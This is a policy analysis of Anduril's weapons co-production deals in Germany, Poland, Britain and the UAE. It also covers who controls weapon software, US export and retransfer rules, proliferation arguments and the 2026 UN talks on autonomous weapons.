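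By late October the venture was in doubt. UNN's *Виробник ракет Ruta для ЗСУ домовився про співпрацю з Helsing* reported that Destinus now planned to make Ruta in Germany with Helsing, a Munich company that develops military AI. The German trade site hartpunkt asked in a headline whether the Rheinmetall venture was already over before it had been founded (*Ist Rheinmetall Destinus Strike Systems noch vor der Gründung bereits Geschichte?* (2026)). Rheinmetall then signalled that the plan might fail, according to Aviation Week's *Rheinmetall Talks With Destinus On Missile JV In Doubt*.

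This matters for Anduril because Ruta and Barracuda compete for much the same orders. Destinus says it has built more than 1,750 Rutas in Europe and now makes more cruise missiles in a month than the whole continent did in a year before Russia's full-scale invasion (Rugamer, 2026, *Destinus' monthly output tops Europe's pre-war annual cruise missile production*). If the venture fails, Rheinmetall will have more reason to return to Barracuda. Rheinmetall would then be offering a missile it has yet to build in Germany, in competition with Ruta, which is already in mass production and has a second German partner.

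### Who can change the code

Germany has taken a different approach to the software for its planned uncrewed combat aircraft. On 4 November 2026 Helsing said it had given the armed forces' procurement office the source code for the first release of MissionOSBw, the mission software at the core of the project. The German state owns this software, according to Großwald's *Helsing Hands BAAINBw the MissionOSBw Source Code* (2026).

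Source code is the text that programmers write and can edit. A supplier normally delivers only the compiled program, which runs but is very hard to read or alter. If a country builds missiles locally but installs a supplier's compiled program in them, its government has much less control over the software than Germany should have over MissionOSBw.

| What the government wants to do | Local factory, supplier's software | State-owned software, with the source code |
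|---|---|---|
| Inspect it | Test how the weapon behaves, and read whatever code the supplier agrees to show | Have its own engineers read the code and search for faults or hidden functions |
| Change it | Adjust the settings provided, and ask the supplier for anything else | Change it directly, or hire another company to do so |
| Keep it running if the supplier withdraws | Use the last version until a licence, key or outside service lapses; new faults stay | Go on repairing and adapting it, given enough engineers, tools and test data |

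The right-hand column describes what ownership makes possible, but Germany still has to make use of it. Helsing's programmers know the code best, and an office that has never maintained such a system could end up paying Helsing for every update anyway. Source code also determines only part of how an AI system behaves. If a neural network mistakes a bus for a missile launcher, the cause usually lies in its training data and the numerical weights it learned, so a government needs those too.

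Battlesuite falls between the two columns. Rheinmetall, a German company, would own and control the link between an Anduril aircraft and the rest of the force, but Anduril would presumably still write the software that flies the aircraft. The German state's approach is less welcome to Anduril. If the government required MissionOSBw in every aircraft it bought for the project, Anduril could still offer Fury's airframe but would lose control of the software on which it has built its business.

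### A thousand missiles a year from Bydgoszcz

Poland's agreement took a little over a year to negotiate. Polska Grupa Zbrojeniowa (PGZ), the state arms group, signed a first accord with Anduril on 27 October 2025. A cooperation agreement followed on 6 July 2026 at PGZ's subsidiary Military Aviation Works No. 2 (WZL-2), a Bydgoszcz plant that spent decades repairing mostly Soviet-designed aircraft. On 2 December, PGZ's vice-president, Arkadiusz Bąk, signed what Rzeczpospolita's *Po tej decyzji po pierwszych dniach wojny nie zabraknie nam pocisków* (2026) calls the final agreement. It covers production, co-production and joint sales. hartpunkt's *PGZ und Anduril schließen Vertrag zur Produktion des Marschflugkörpers Barracuda-500 in Polen* (4 December 2026) describes it as an agreement on delivery and technology transfer.

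The published terms are as follows:

| Term | What is public |
|---|---|
| Capacity | About 1,000 missiles a year, depending on orders |
| First missiles | Assembled within 12 months |
| Price | Anduril's target of about $200,000 each |
| Polish order | No quantity published |
| Contract value | Not published |
| Local share | To rise over time; no schedule published |

The biggest weakness is that Poland has not ordered any missiles. In July, Rzeczpospolita's *Rusza produkcja pocisków Barracuda w Polsce?* (2026) warned that no production line would move to Poland until the defence ministry bought missiles, and the ministry had not signed anything by then. The article mentioned talks about roughly 3,000 missiles a year, three times the capacity in the December agreement. Money is unlikely to be the obstacle. A thousand missiles a year at the target price would cost $200 million, about 0.4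 percent of the €43.7 billion that Poland can borrow through SAFE, the EU's defence loan scheme.

SAFE also sets the most precise test of how Polish the missile becomes. Parts from outside the EU, the wider European Economic Area and Ukraine may account for no more than 35 percent of the cost, or about $70,000 of a $200,000 missile. The first missiles will presumably fail that test because they will be assembled from American-supplied components, according to the Polish government's *Poland strengthens its security and deepens defense cooperation with the United States* (2026). PGZ wants a Polish version that qualifies, which other EU countries could then buy with their own loans (Adamowski, *Polish defense giant PGZ to produce Anduril’s Barracuda cruise missile*, 2026).

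Until local suppliers take over, Anduril or the US government could halt the production line in Bydgoszcz by withholding kits. Kits may also be scarce because deliveries of the same missile to the US military are due to begin in 2027, when Bydgoszcz needs parts for its first missiles.

The design should make it easier to change suppliers than it is for most missiles. Anduril says that Barracuda has half as many parts as comparable missiles and needs 95 percent less tooling, and that about 70 percent of its components come from the civilian market. The company has also fitted it with four alternative turbojet engines so that a shortage of one does not stop production. Barracuda is the closest Anduril has come to the missile built in a car factory that Luckey talks about, and it partly answers the objection that simple airframes do not relieve shortages of components. Anduril buys most of the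 parts, so the useful technology to transfer to Polish suppliers would be drawings, specifications and test methods more than machines.

Rzeczpospolita reports that the Barracuda's target price is between a few times and more than ten times lower than that of the Tomahawk or the JASSM-ER, two established American cruise missiles. But the Barracuda carries about 45 kilograms of explosive, compared with roughly 450 for the other two, so the cost per kilogram delivered may be similar. It makes sense against radars, fuel stores and parked aircraft, or in numbers large enough to exhaust air defences, but it is a poor substitute for the larger missiles against a bunker or a large bridge.

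Großwald's *Poland's PGZ and Anduril Sign to Produce the Barracuda-500M Cruise Missile* (2026) argues that Poland's method is to take a proven American design, build it at home, and "own the stockpile and the decision to fire it". This seems right for the first days of a war, when Poland would have missiles in its depots and would not have to wait for deliveries. It is less convincing for the sixth month, when Russia would have changed its jamming and decoys. Poland would then need new software as well as new missiles, because Barracuda finds its target with an optical seeker and can share target data with other missiles through Lattice, Anduril's software.

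Polish officials have said little about who would write the missile's software. The government describes the missile as built on Anduril's "unique software solutions". According to WZL 2, PGZ's chief executive, Adam Leszkiewicz, said that companies in the group will help to develop the missile and adapt it for Polish and European use. That could involve access to source code, or little more than fitting a Polish radio and launcher. Rzeczpospolita reported that in November 2025 PGZ told the defence publisher Janes that the Polish version's name and technical specifications were not yet settled.

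Even so, Poland's agreement is far firmer than Rheinmetall's. It names a plant, a yearly capacity and a deadline, and PGZ, unlike Taiwan's weapons institute, secured its rights before the time allowed to meet its deadline began to run. When the agreement was signed in July, more than a year after the German announcement, Poland's defence minister, Władysław Kosiniak-Kamysz, called it the first of its type between Anduril and a European partner.

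The December terms may also limit Rheinmetall's role. According to Bąk, PGZ will be Barracuda's exclusive co-producer and its exclusive representative for eastern and northern Europe. If the regional limit applies to both rights, Rheinmetall can still build the missile for Germany and its western neighbours. If it applies only to sales representation, PGZ's co-production right is exclusive everywhere, and a German production line would need its agreement.

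### Britain's drones for Ukraine

Anduril's best-known British deal was to supply attack drones to Ukraine. In March 2025 the British government announced contracts worth nearly £30 million for Altius-600M and Altius-700M drones, with money from an international fund that Britain administers. On the ladder, this is a purchase of finished weapons on behalf of a third country.

The factory is much less certain. Sacra's *Anduril Localizes R&D and Production for Europe*, an investor research note, mentions a planned British factory as one way Anduril helps European governments treat spending on its weapons as support for domestic industry. A plan is weak evidence without a site, a product or an opening date. In June 2026 the Financial Times still described production in Europe as something Anduril would consider, which suggests that no large British production line was running. A single batch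 of drones for Ukraine would not keep a factory busy for long, so its future probably depends on an order from Britain's forces.

### Failures in tests and in Ukraine

Ukraine is the hardest test Anduril's drones have faced, and the published accounts are mostly unfavourable. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that front-line soldiers of Ukraine's security service had stopped using Altius drones in 2024 after they crashed and missed their targets. Reuters, which spoke to over twelve sources, among them ex-employees, officers and drone specialists near the front line, found that some Anduril drones had performed worse in tests and combat than the company claimed. Albergotti (2025), in *Anduril CEO*, summarises their impact in Ukraine as "limited" and also mentions failing undersea vehicles. Australia and Taiwan have both ordered underwater vehicles from Anduril, so they have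 good reason to ask which models failed and why.

Anduril defends itself by saying that it works by trial and error, as Silicon Valley companies do. Schimpf told Albergotti that "people get grumpy" when someone disrupts an industry, and that established contractors were "fighting dirty". He may be right about his competitors' motives, but they do not explain why a drone crashed, and soldiers at the front have no obvious interest in protecting Lockheed Martin. Albergotti thinks Anduril is doing very well if the worst complaint is that its products sometimes fail in testing. That is reasonable, since a company whose tests never fail is probably not trying anything difficult, but it does not cover failures in combat.

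Such reports go out of date quickly. A drone that failed against Russian jamming in 2024 may have had different radios, navigation and software from one delivered in 2026, so its failure is good evidence about the older version but weaker evidence about the newer one. Britain ordered Altius drones for Ukraine after Ukraine's security service had reportedly stopped using them. Anduril may have fixed the faults by then, or other Ukrainian units may have found the drones more useful.

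The same caution applies to good results, such as the Taiwanese army's perfect score with Altius in June 2026. Even 30 hits out of 30 without jamming would be compatible with a true failure rate of nearly 10 percent. A buyer would learn more from failure rates for each version, along with the conditions of each flight and the time Anduril took to fix each fault. Anduril has not published these figures.

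Anduril's defence of its early failures also raises a problem for local production. If those failures matter little because the company improves its weapons quickly, then much of what a customer is paying for is the later improvements. Being able to build last year's model therefore gives a government less independence when the weapon changes quickly.

### Arsenal-2

Schimpf told the Financial Times that Anduril might eventually build a large plant of its own in Europe, an "Arsenal-2" modelled on Arsenal-1, the factory it is building in Ohio. He called the ability to produce "probably the biggest deterrent gap" in the western alliance and said that allies should help produce weapons as well as buy them. This is a much warmer view of foreign factories than Luckey's "consolation prize". Schimpf also said that Anduril had designed most of its key components in-house so that local suppliers could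 make them, and that allies could tailor the weapons they built to their own needs.

Arsenal-2 has no announced site, budget or customer. If Anduril built it, the plant would add more capacity than a converted repair works could, and would give European suppliers a larger market. But Anduril would own it, whereas the Polish state owns the plant in Bydgoszcz and would keep the building, tools and workforce if the partnership ended. The two plants might also compete, because PGZ is relying partly on orders from neighbouring countries to reach a thousand missiles a year, and a large Anduril factory elsewhere in Europe would need many of the same customers.

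## Who controls the weapons, and does shared production spread them?

Poland will need U.S. consent before it sells Barracudas made in Bydgoszcz to another country. This retransfer rule is the main legal barrier to the weapons spreading further, and Anduril's chief executive wants to loosen it.

### How US consent follows a design abroad

ITAR works largely through contracts. An American company that licenses a foreign manufacturer to make a weapon must include in the agreement the clauses set out in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Additional clauses required only in manufacturing license agreements* (2024).

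| What the foreign factory wants to do | What the clauses require |
|---|---|
| Start work under the agreement, or extend or amend it | Written approval from the State Department |
| Sell outside the agreed territory | US approval; for "significant military equipment", before the factory even commits to a sale |
| Sell to a private buyer inside the territory | US approval, unless the buyer is acting for a government there |
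| Build the weapon into a larger product and sell that | The same consent as for the weapon alone |
| Go on selling after the agreement ends | The same consent, because the clauses stay binding |

The factory or its American partner must also report each year what it sold, to whom and for how much. The Code of Federal Regulations (2021) requires written approval before an owner transfers a weapon to any "end-user, end-use, or destination" that the export licence does not name. PGZ's exclusive right to represent Barracuda in eastern and northern Europe is therefore worth little in any country that the State Department leaves out of the approved territory.

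These clauses are promises, and Washington enforces them mainly by threatening to withhold other military support. Iran, for example, bought American F-14 fighters under the Shah, and the United States cut off spare parts after the 1979 revolution. Iran kept some of the aircraft flying for decades by stripping others and smuggling components, but it could never use the fleet freely. A domestic factory would have spared it most of that trouble, but few allies today would risk losing support for their F-35s by breaking the terms on a batch of drones.

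### Luckey's deference to Washington

Luckey accepts this arrangement and goes further than the law requires. He said at the Singapore Airshow in February 2026, "I'm never going to promise to do something the U.S. wouldn't do" (Gordon, 2026, *Anduril founder Palmer Luckey wants to arm the U.S.’s allies*). When Gordon asked whether he would sell weapons to North Korea, he replied, "If the U.S. asks me to, yes."

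Luckey argues that elected governments should decide who may buy weapons, because executives who pick their own customers are making foreign policy. He called the alternative a "corporatocracy" in an interview with the New York Post (Angelo, 2026, *Palmer Luckey says Silicon Valley has the Pentagon all wrong*). He was commenting on the AI company Anthropic, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

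Part of this is legal prudence. Exporting without a licence is a crime, and Luckey told Gordon that he was "not willing to go to prison to sell you spare parts". Legal prudence doesn't explain his North Korea answer, because American law lets an arms maker turn down a foreign customer that Washington has approved. A company that did so would lose a sale, but it would hardly be taking over foreign policy, since the government could look for another seller. Luckey's rule also prevents him from applying his own condition, that America should arm countries willing to fight for themselves. He doesn't simply wait for instructions, either. He has discussed arms sales to Taiwan with Trump in person, which is normal in his trade but fits poorly with calling himself "an appendage of the will of the people".

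Some allies have reason to find the rule reassuring. A government with a defence treaty and experienced diplomats in Washington knows whom to negotiate with, and does not depend on a company founder's personal decisions. In 2022, Elon Musk refused Ukraine's request to switch on his Starlink satellite service for an attack on the Russian fleet in Crimea.

For others, the rule only moves the risk from Luckey to the White House. Gordon notes that Trump has repeatedly quarrelled with South Korea, Japan, Canada and the European Union over tariffs and defence spending, and many of Anduril's potential customers have much looser ties to Washington than those four. Luckey's answer to them was "I can't reassure them." The Stimson Center's *The America First Arms Transfer Strategy Reorders US Arms Transfer Priorities* describes the United States as an "increasingly capricious and potentially adversarial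 supplier". That criticism is of the administration, not Anduril, but Anduril's customers depend on both, as Taiwan found when Trump held back its arms package.

### American capacity or shared production

Schimpf wants Washington to loosen export controls on cheap weapons that rely on commercial technology, while keeping the traditional controls on high-end weapons such as the F-35. He told the Financial Times in June 2026 that there is an "export control reset that needs to happen". For the cheap weapons, he doubts that "the protection goals are . . . correctly framed anymore". Looser controls make sense for airframes and engines, because there is little point in guarding the drawings of a part that anyone can buy. The case is less convincing for software, which is Anduril's main advantage and which a thief can copy in seconds.

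Schimpf thinks the administration is open to the idea, and some evidence supports him. On 6 February 2026 Trump signed an order, *Establishing an America First Arms Transfer Strategy*. It gave officials 60 days to plan a lighter version of the "onerous" process for approving retransfers, and 120 days to draw up a catalogue of weapons that allies should buy. Partners that have spent on their own defence, or that matter to American war plans or economic security, get priority. But Mondaq's *New Executive Order Establishing an America First Arms Transfer Strategy* notes that the order does not amend the Arms Export Control Act, the law that ITAR is based on.

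The order's main aim, "using foreign purchases and capital to build American production and capacity", also conflicts with Schimpf's, and the text does not mention co-production. As long as Bydgoszcz assembles Poland's missile from American kits, for example, Polish money supports American suppliers, as Trump intends. To qualify for EU loans, however, PGZ must replace most of those American parts with European ones. Luckey told Gordon that Washington nevertheless has "an appetite" for production in Asia, because it regards a Japan that builds no weapons of its own as "basically a freeloader". The administration seems to want allies both to build more for themselves and to buy more from America, and it has not said which takes priority.

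Embree and Fein (2026), writing for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington, argue in detail for sharing more with allies. *Four Defense Export Reforms for the United States* proposes a "TRUST bubble" of allies in tiers, with more exemptions from export controls in the higher tiers. A country's tier would depend on factors including its own export controls, its cyber defences and its progress towards spending 3.5 percent of GDP on defence. The model is AUKUS, the pact with Australia and Britain, which already exempts much defence trade from licensing but excludes most missile technology. Embree and Fein would include missiles because munitions are the allies' greatest shortage.

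In *Implications of Trump's Arms Sales Strategy*, a brief for the University of California's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation, Fang (2026) agrees that co-production can shorten backlogs and cut costs. But Fang warns that each additional government or company involved can slow decisions and deliveries, and that foreign production lines may hurt some American firms and eventually weaken production at home. Political rifts are another risk. Fang notes that the war with Iran deepened them, and that the United States afterwards had to cancel some arms transfers to Europe.

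Heritage has the better industrial argument for now. American factories cannot fill their existing orders, so a Polish or Taiwanese production line takes little work from them. But a new line can add only as many missiles as the supply of the scarcest part allows. Japan has had US permission to build the PAC-3 air-defence interceptor since 2005. *Beyond Barriers* (Ferrara, Howard and Ketter, 2026) reports that Boeing delivered a record 500-odd seekers for the interceptor in 2024 and Japan still faced delays.

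Fang's political objection is harder to answer. Embree and Fein insist that Washington should control the bubble and be able to revoke any member's privileges, so a government that fears arbitrary American decisions would gain little from those privileges.

### The case that shared production spreads weapons

Published criticism of Anduril has mostly been about whether its drones work. The argument that shared production spreads weapons comes from opponents of autonomous weapons and of loose arms exports in general. They reason that more factories will make more and cheaper weapons, which will spread through sales and leaks. They expect governments that get these weapons to use force more readily, because they can fight without risking many soldiers.

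The best historical evidence on leaks comes from nuclear technology. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan worked for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, a uranium-enrichment company set up jointly by Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands. Shared production gave him access to centrifuge designs, which he took home to Pakistan, and his network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. But this is only one case, and the secrets were far rarer than anything in a cheap cruise missile, so it doesn't show how often a drone factory would leak.

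A closer parallel is Russia's production of Iranian Shahed attack drones for its war in Ukraine. Russia first imported the drones, then acquired the design, built a factory in Tatarstan and began making its own modified versions in very large numbers. Within about two years, one production deal had turned Russia from a customer into an independent manufacturer. But Russia was already a major arms producer, and Iran had little leverage over it. Poland relies on the United States for much more than drones, so it has stronger reasons to keep its promises to Washington.

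Armed drones have spread as they have become cheaper. Around 2010 only the United States, Britain and Israel had used them in war, and now dozens of countries own them. Most of the newer owners bought finished aircraft from China or Turkey, so this is evidence that affordable suppliers spread weapons, but there is little evidence here about whether joint factories do.

Countries can also build small drones without a foreign designer. In *A Return to In-House Weapons Development*, Weaver (2025) estimates that about ten engineers costing under $5 million a year could develop autonomous attack drones from parts such as $10 microcontrollers and $50 computers. Weaver runs a drone company, and this is an estimate rather than a result. But Ferrara and colleagues report that Ukraine made 100,000 interceptor drones in 2025 at $1,000 to $2,000 each. This evidence makes the spread of small drones look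 almost certain and Anduril's factories look less responsible for it.

The claim that governments will fight more readily has the weakest support. In 2011 the Obama administration told Congress that the bombing of Libya did not amount to "hostilities" under the War Powers Resolution, partly because American forces faced so little danger. This suggests that lower risk to soldiers can weaken a legal check on war. But in June 2019, after Iran shot down an American surveillance drone, Trump called off a retaliatory strike that he thought was out of proportion to the loss of an uncrewed aircraft. Uncrewed weapons may make fighting easier both to start and to stop. Both cases involve a superpower acting far from home, so they don't show how Taiwan or Poland would behave.

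Luckey's premise that American voters are weary of war partly supports his critics' argument. If the burden of long wars restrains governments, weapons that reduce that burden weaken the restraint. This may be a good thing for a country facing invasion, since deterrence depends on the attacker believing that the defender will shoot back.

### Which objection the replies answer

Embree and Fein reply that America's rivals already sell such weapons. The 35 members of the Missile Technology Control Regime, which began in 1987, limit their exports of missiles and drones. Embree and Fein say that China, Iran and Russia spread the technology anyway, while the United States and other "responsible countries sat back and watched". Their reply addresses the concern about spread only where an American refusal would send the buyer to a rival, as when the United Arab Emirates bought Chinese armed drones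 after Washington declined to sell it armed Predators. Taiwan and Poland would not turn to those rivals, so the reply does little to justify the production lines Anduril has discussed there.

Another reply is that allies would build these weapons anyway. Ukraine's output supports this for small drones, and the German plans for the Ruta missile support it for larger weapons. If so, co-production could spread weapons less than the likely alternative, because Washington can veto exports of an American design but not of a country's own. This is the strongest answer to the critics, but it holds only if Washington keeps its veto and uses it. A reset that made retransfer nearly automatic would remove that advantage. Luckey also urges Taiwan to become an arms exporter, which would add a seller no matter who holds the veto.

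Luckey's best-known moral argument is about landmines. In his April 2025 TED talk, he said there was "no moral high ground" in refusing AI if the result is a mine that cannot tell a school bus full of children from Russian armour, as Defence Connect's *No moral high ground in losing autonomous systems war, says Luckey* reported. He tells people who want to prevent autonomous weapons that such weapons have existed for a long time, citing missiles that home in on radar by themselves and naval guns that automatically shoot down incoming missiles.

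This is a fair answer to anyone who objects to autonomy as such, provided the machine can recognise the bus. It does not answer the objection about spread, because a more discriminating mine is still one more weapon, and its owner chooses the targets. The naval guns are also a poor precedent, since they sit on expensive warships with crews. Most countries banned anti-personnel landmines in a 1997 treaty, long after armies had come to rely on them, so landmines do not show that a weapon already in use cannot be banned. Poland and four other states on or near Russia's border have since decided to leave the treaty, which suggests that such bans hold best among countries that feel safe.

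### EDGE and the question of who counts as an ally

Anduril's venture in the United Arab Emirates tests how broadly "ally" can be defined. The National (2025) reported in November that Anduril and EDGE, the country's biggest defence group, which is state-owned, would set up the EDGE–Anduril Production Alliance. The venture's first product is Omen, a three-metre drone that takes off from its tail and then flies like an aeroplane. The UAE has ordered 50, according to Defence Industry Europe's *EDGE and Anduril to launch joint venture in UAE*, and the venture was then waiting for final approval from both governments. That approval has not been publicly confirmed.

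Unlike the Polish plant, the UAE plant would have a firm order from the start. It is also meant to export. Zawya's *EDGE Group and Anduril Industries to form landmark UAE-US joint venture*, the companies' own announcement, describes civil and military work in "the Middle East and surrounding regions". Middle East Online's *US, UAE arms form joint venture to develop Omen drones* reports plans to export Omen from the UAE.

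Of Anduril's factories, the one in the UAE is the most likely to justify the critics' fear about retransfer. The UAE is a long-standing American partner but, unlike Japan and Poland, has no mutual defence treaty with the United States. UN investigators have accused it of breaking the arms embargo on Libya and described reports that it armed a militia in Sudan as credible. The UAE denies both. It would also struggle to enter Heritage's bubble, because Embree and Fein would disqualify countries with Huawei telecommunications networks in their critical infrastructure, and Emirati operators built their networks partly with Huawei equipment.

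Under Luckey's rule, Anduril's partners are whichever countries Washington approves, and those change over time. In a December interview for the US embassy in Tokyo, he predicted that America would one day be friends with a "reformed China" and sell it weapons, according to Defence Connect's *Luckey forecasts American return to ‘weapons sales, friendship’ with reformed China*. A customer can likewise become an enemy, and by then it may have had the weapons' drawings for years.

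### The UN talks

Governments have spent more than a decade discussing limits on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, wanted negotiations on an agreement to begin by the end of 2026. Le Poidevin (2026) reported in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* that diplomats were already doubtful in September because the United States and Russia opposed international rules.

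A UN conference in Geneva ended on 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, but no commitment to make it binding, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Decisions need consensus, so one country can block them. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), summarising the Guardian, attributes the weaker text to Russian objections that negotiators could not overcome in an all-night session. Activists blamed the United States as well. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement", while Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, complained that states had agreed only to keep talking for a 14th year.

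Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed starting negotiations on firm rules. None of them has a production deal with Anduril. The conference worked by consensus, so no vote count shows whether Australia, Germany, Poland or Britain would have accepted a binding treaty. Taiwan is not a UN member and has no seat in the talks.

Even a strong treaty might have changed little about where Anduril's weapons are made. The seven countries' proposal concerned machines that kill without human control, and many Anduril products leave the decision to strike to a person. A government could accept such a treaty in full and still license a factory abroad to build and export missiles that require an operator's approval to strike. The software that requires this approval would then be very important, because anyone able to rewrite it could remove the requirement.
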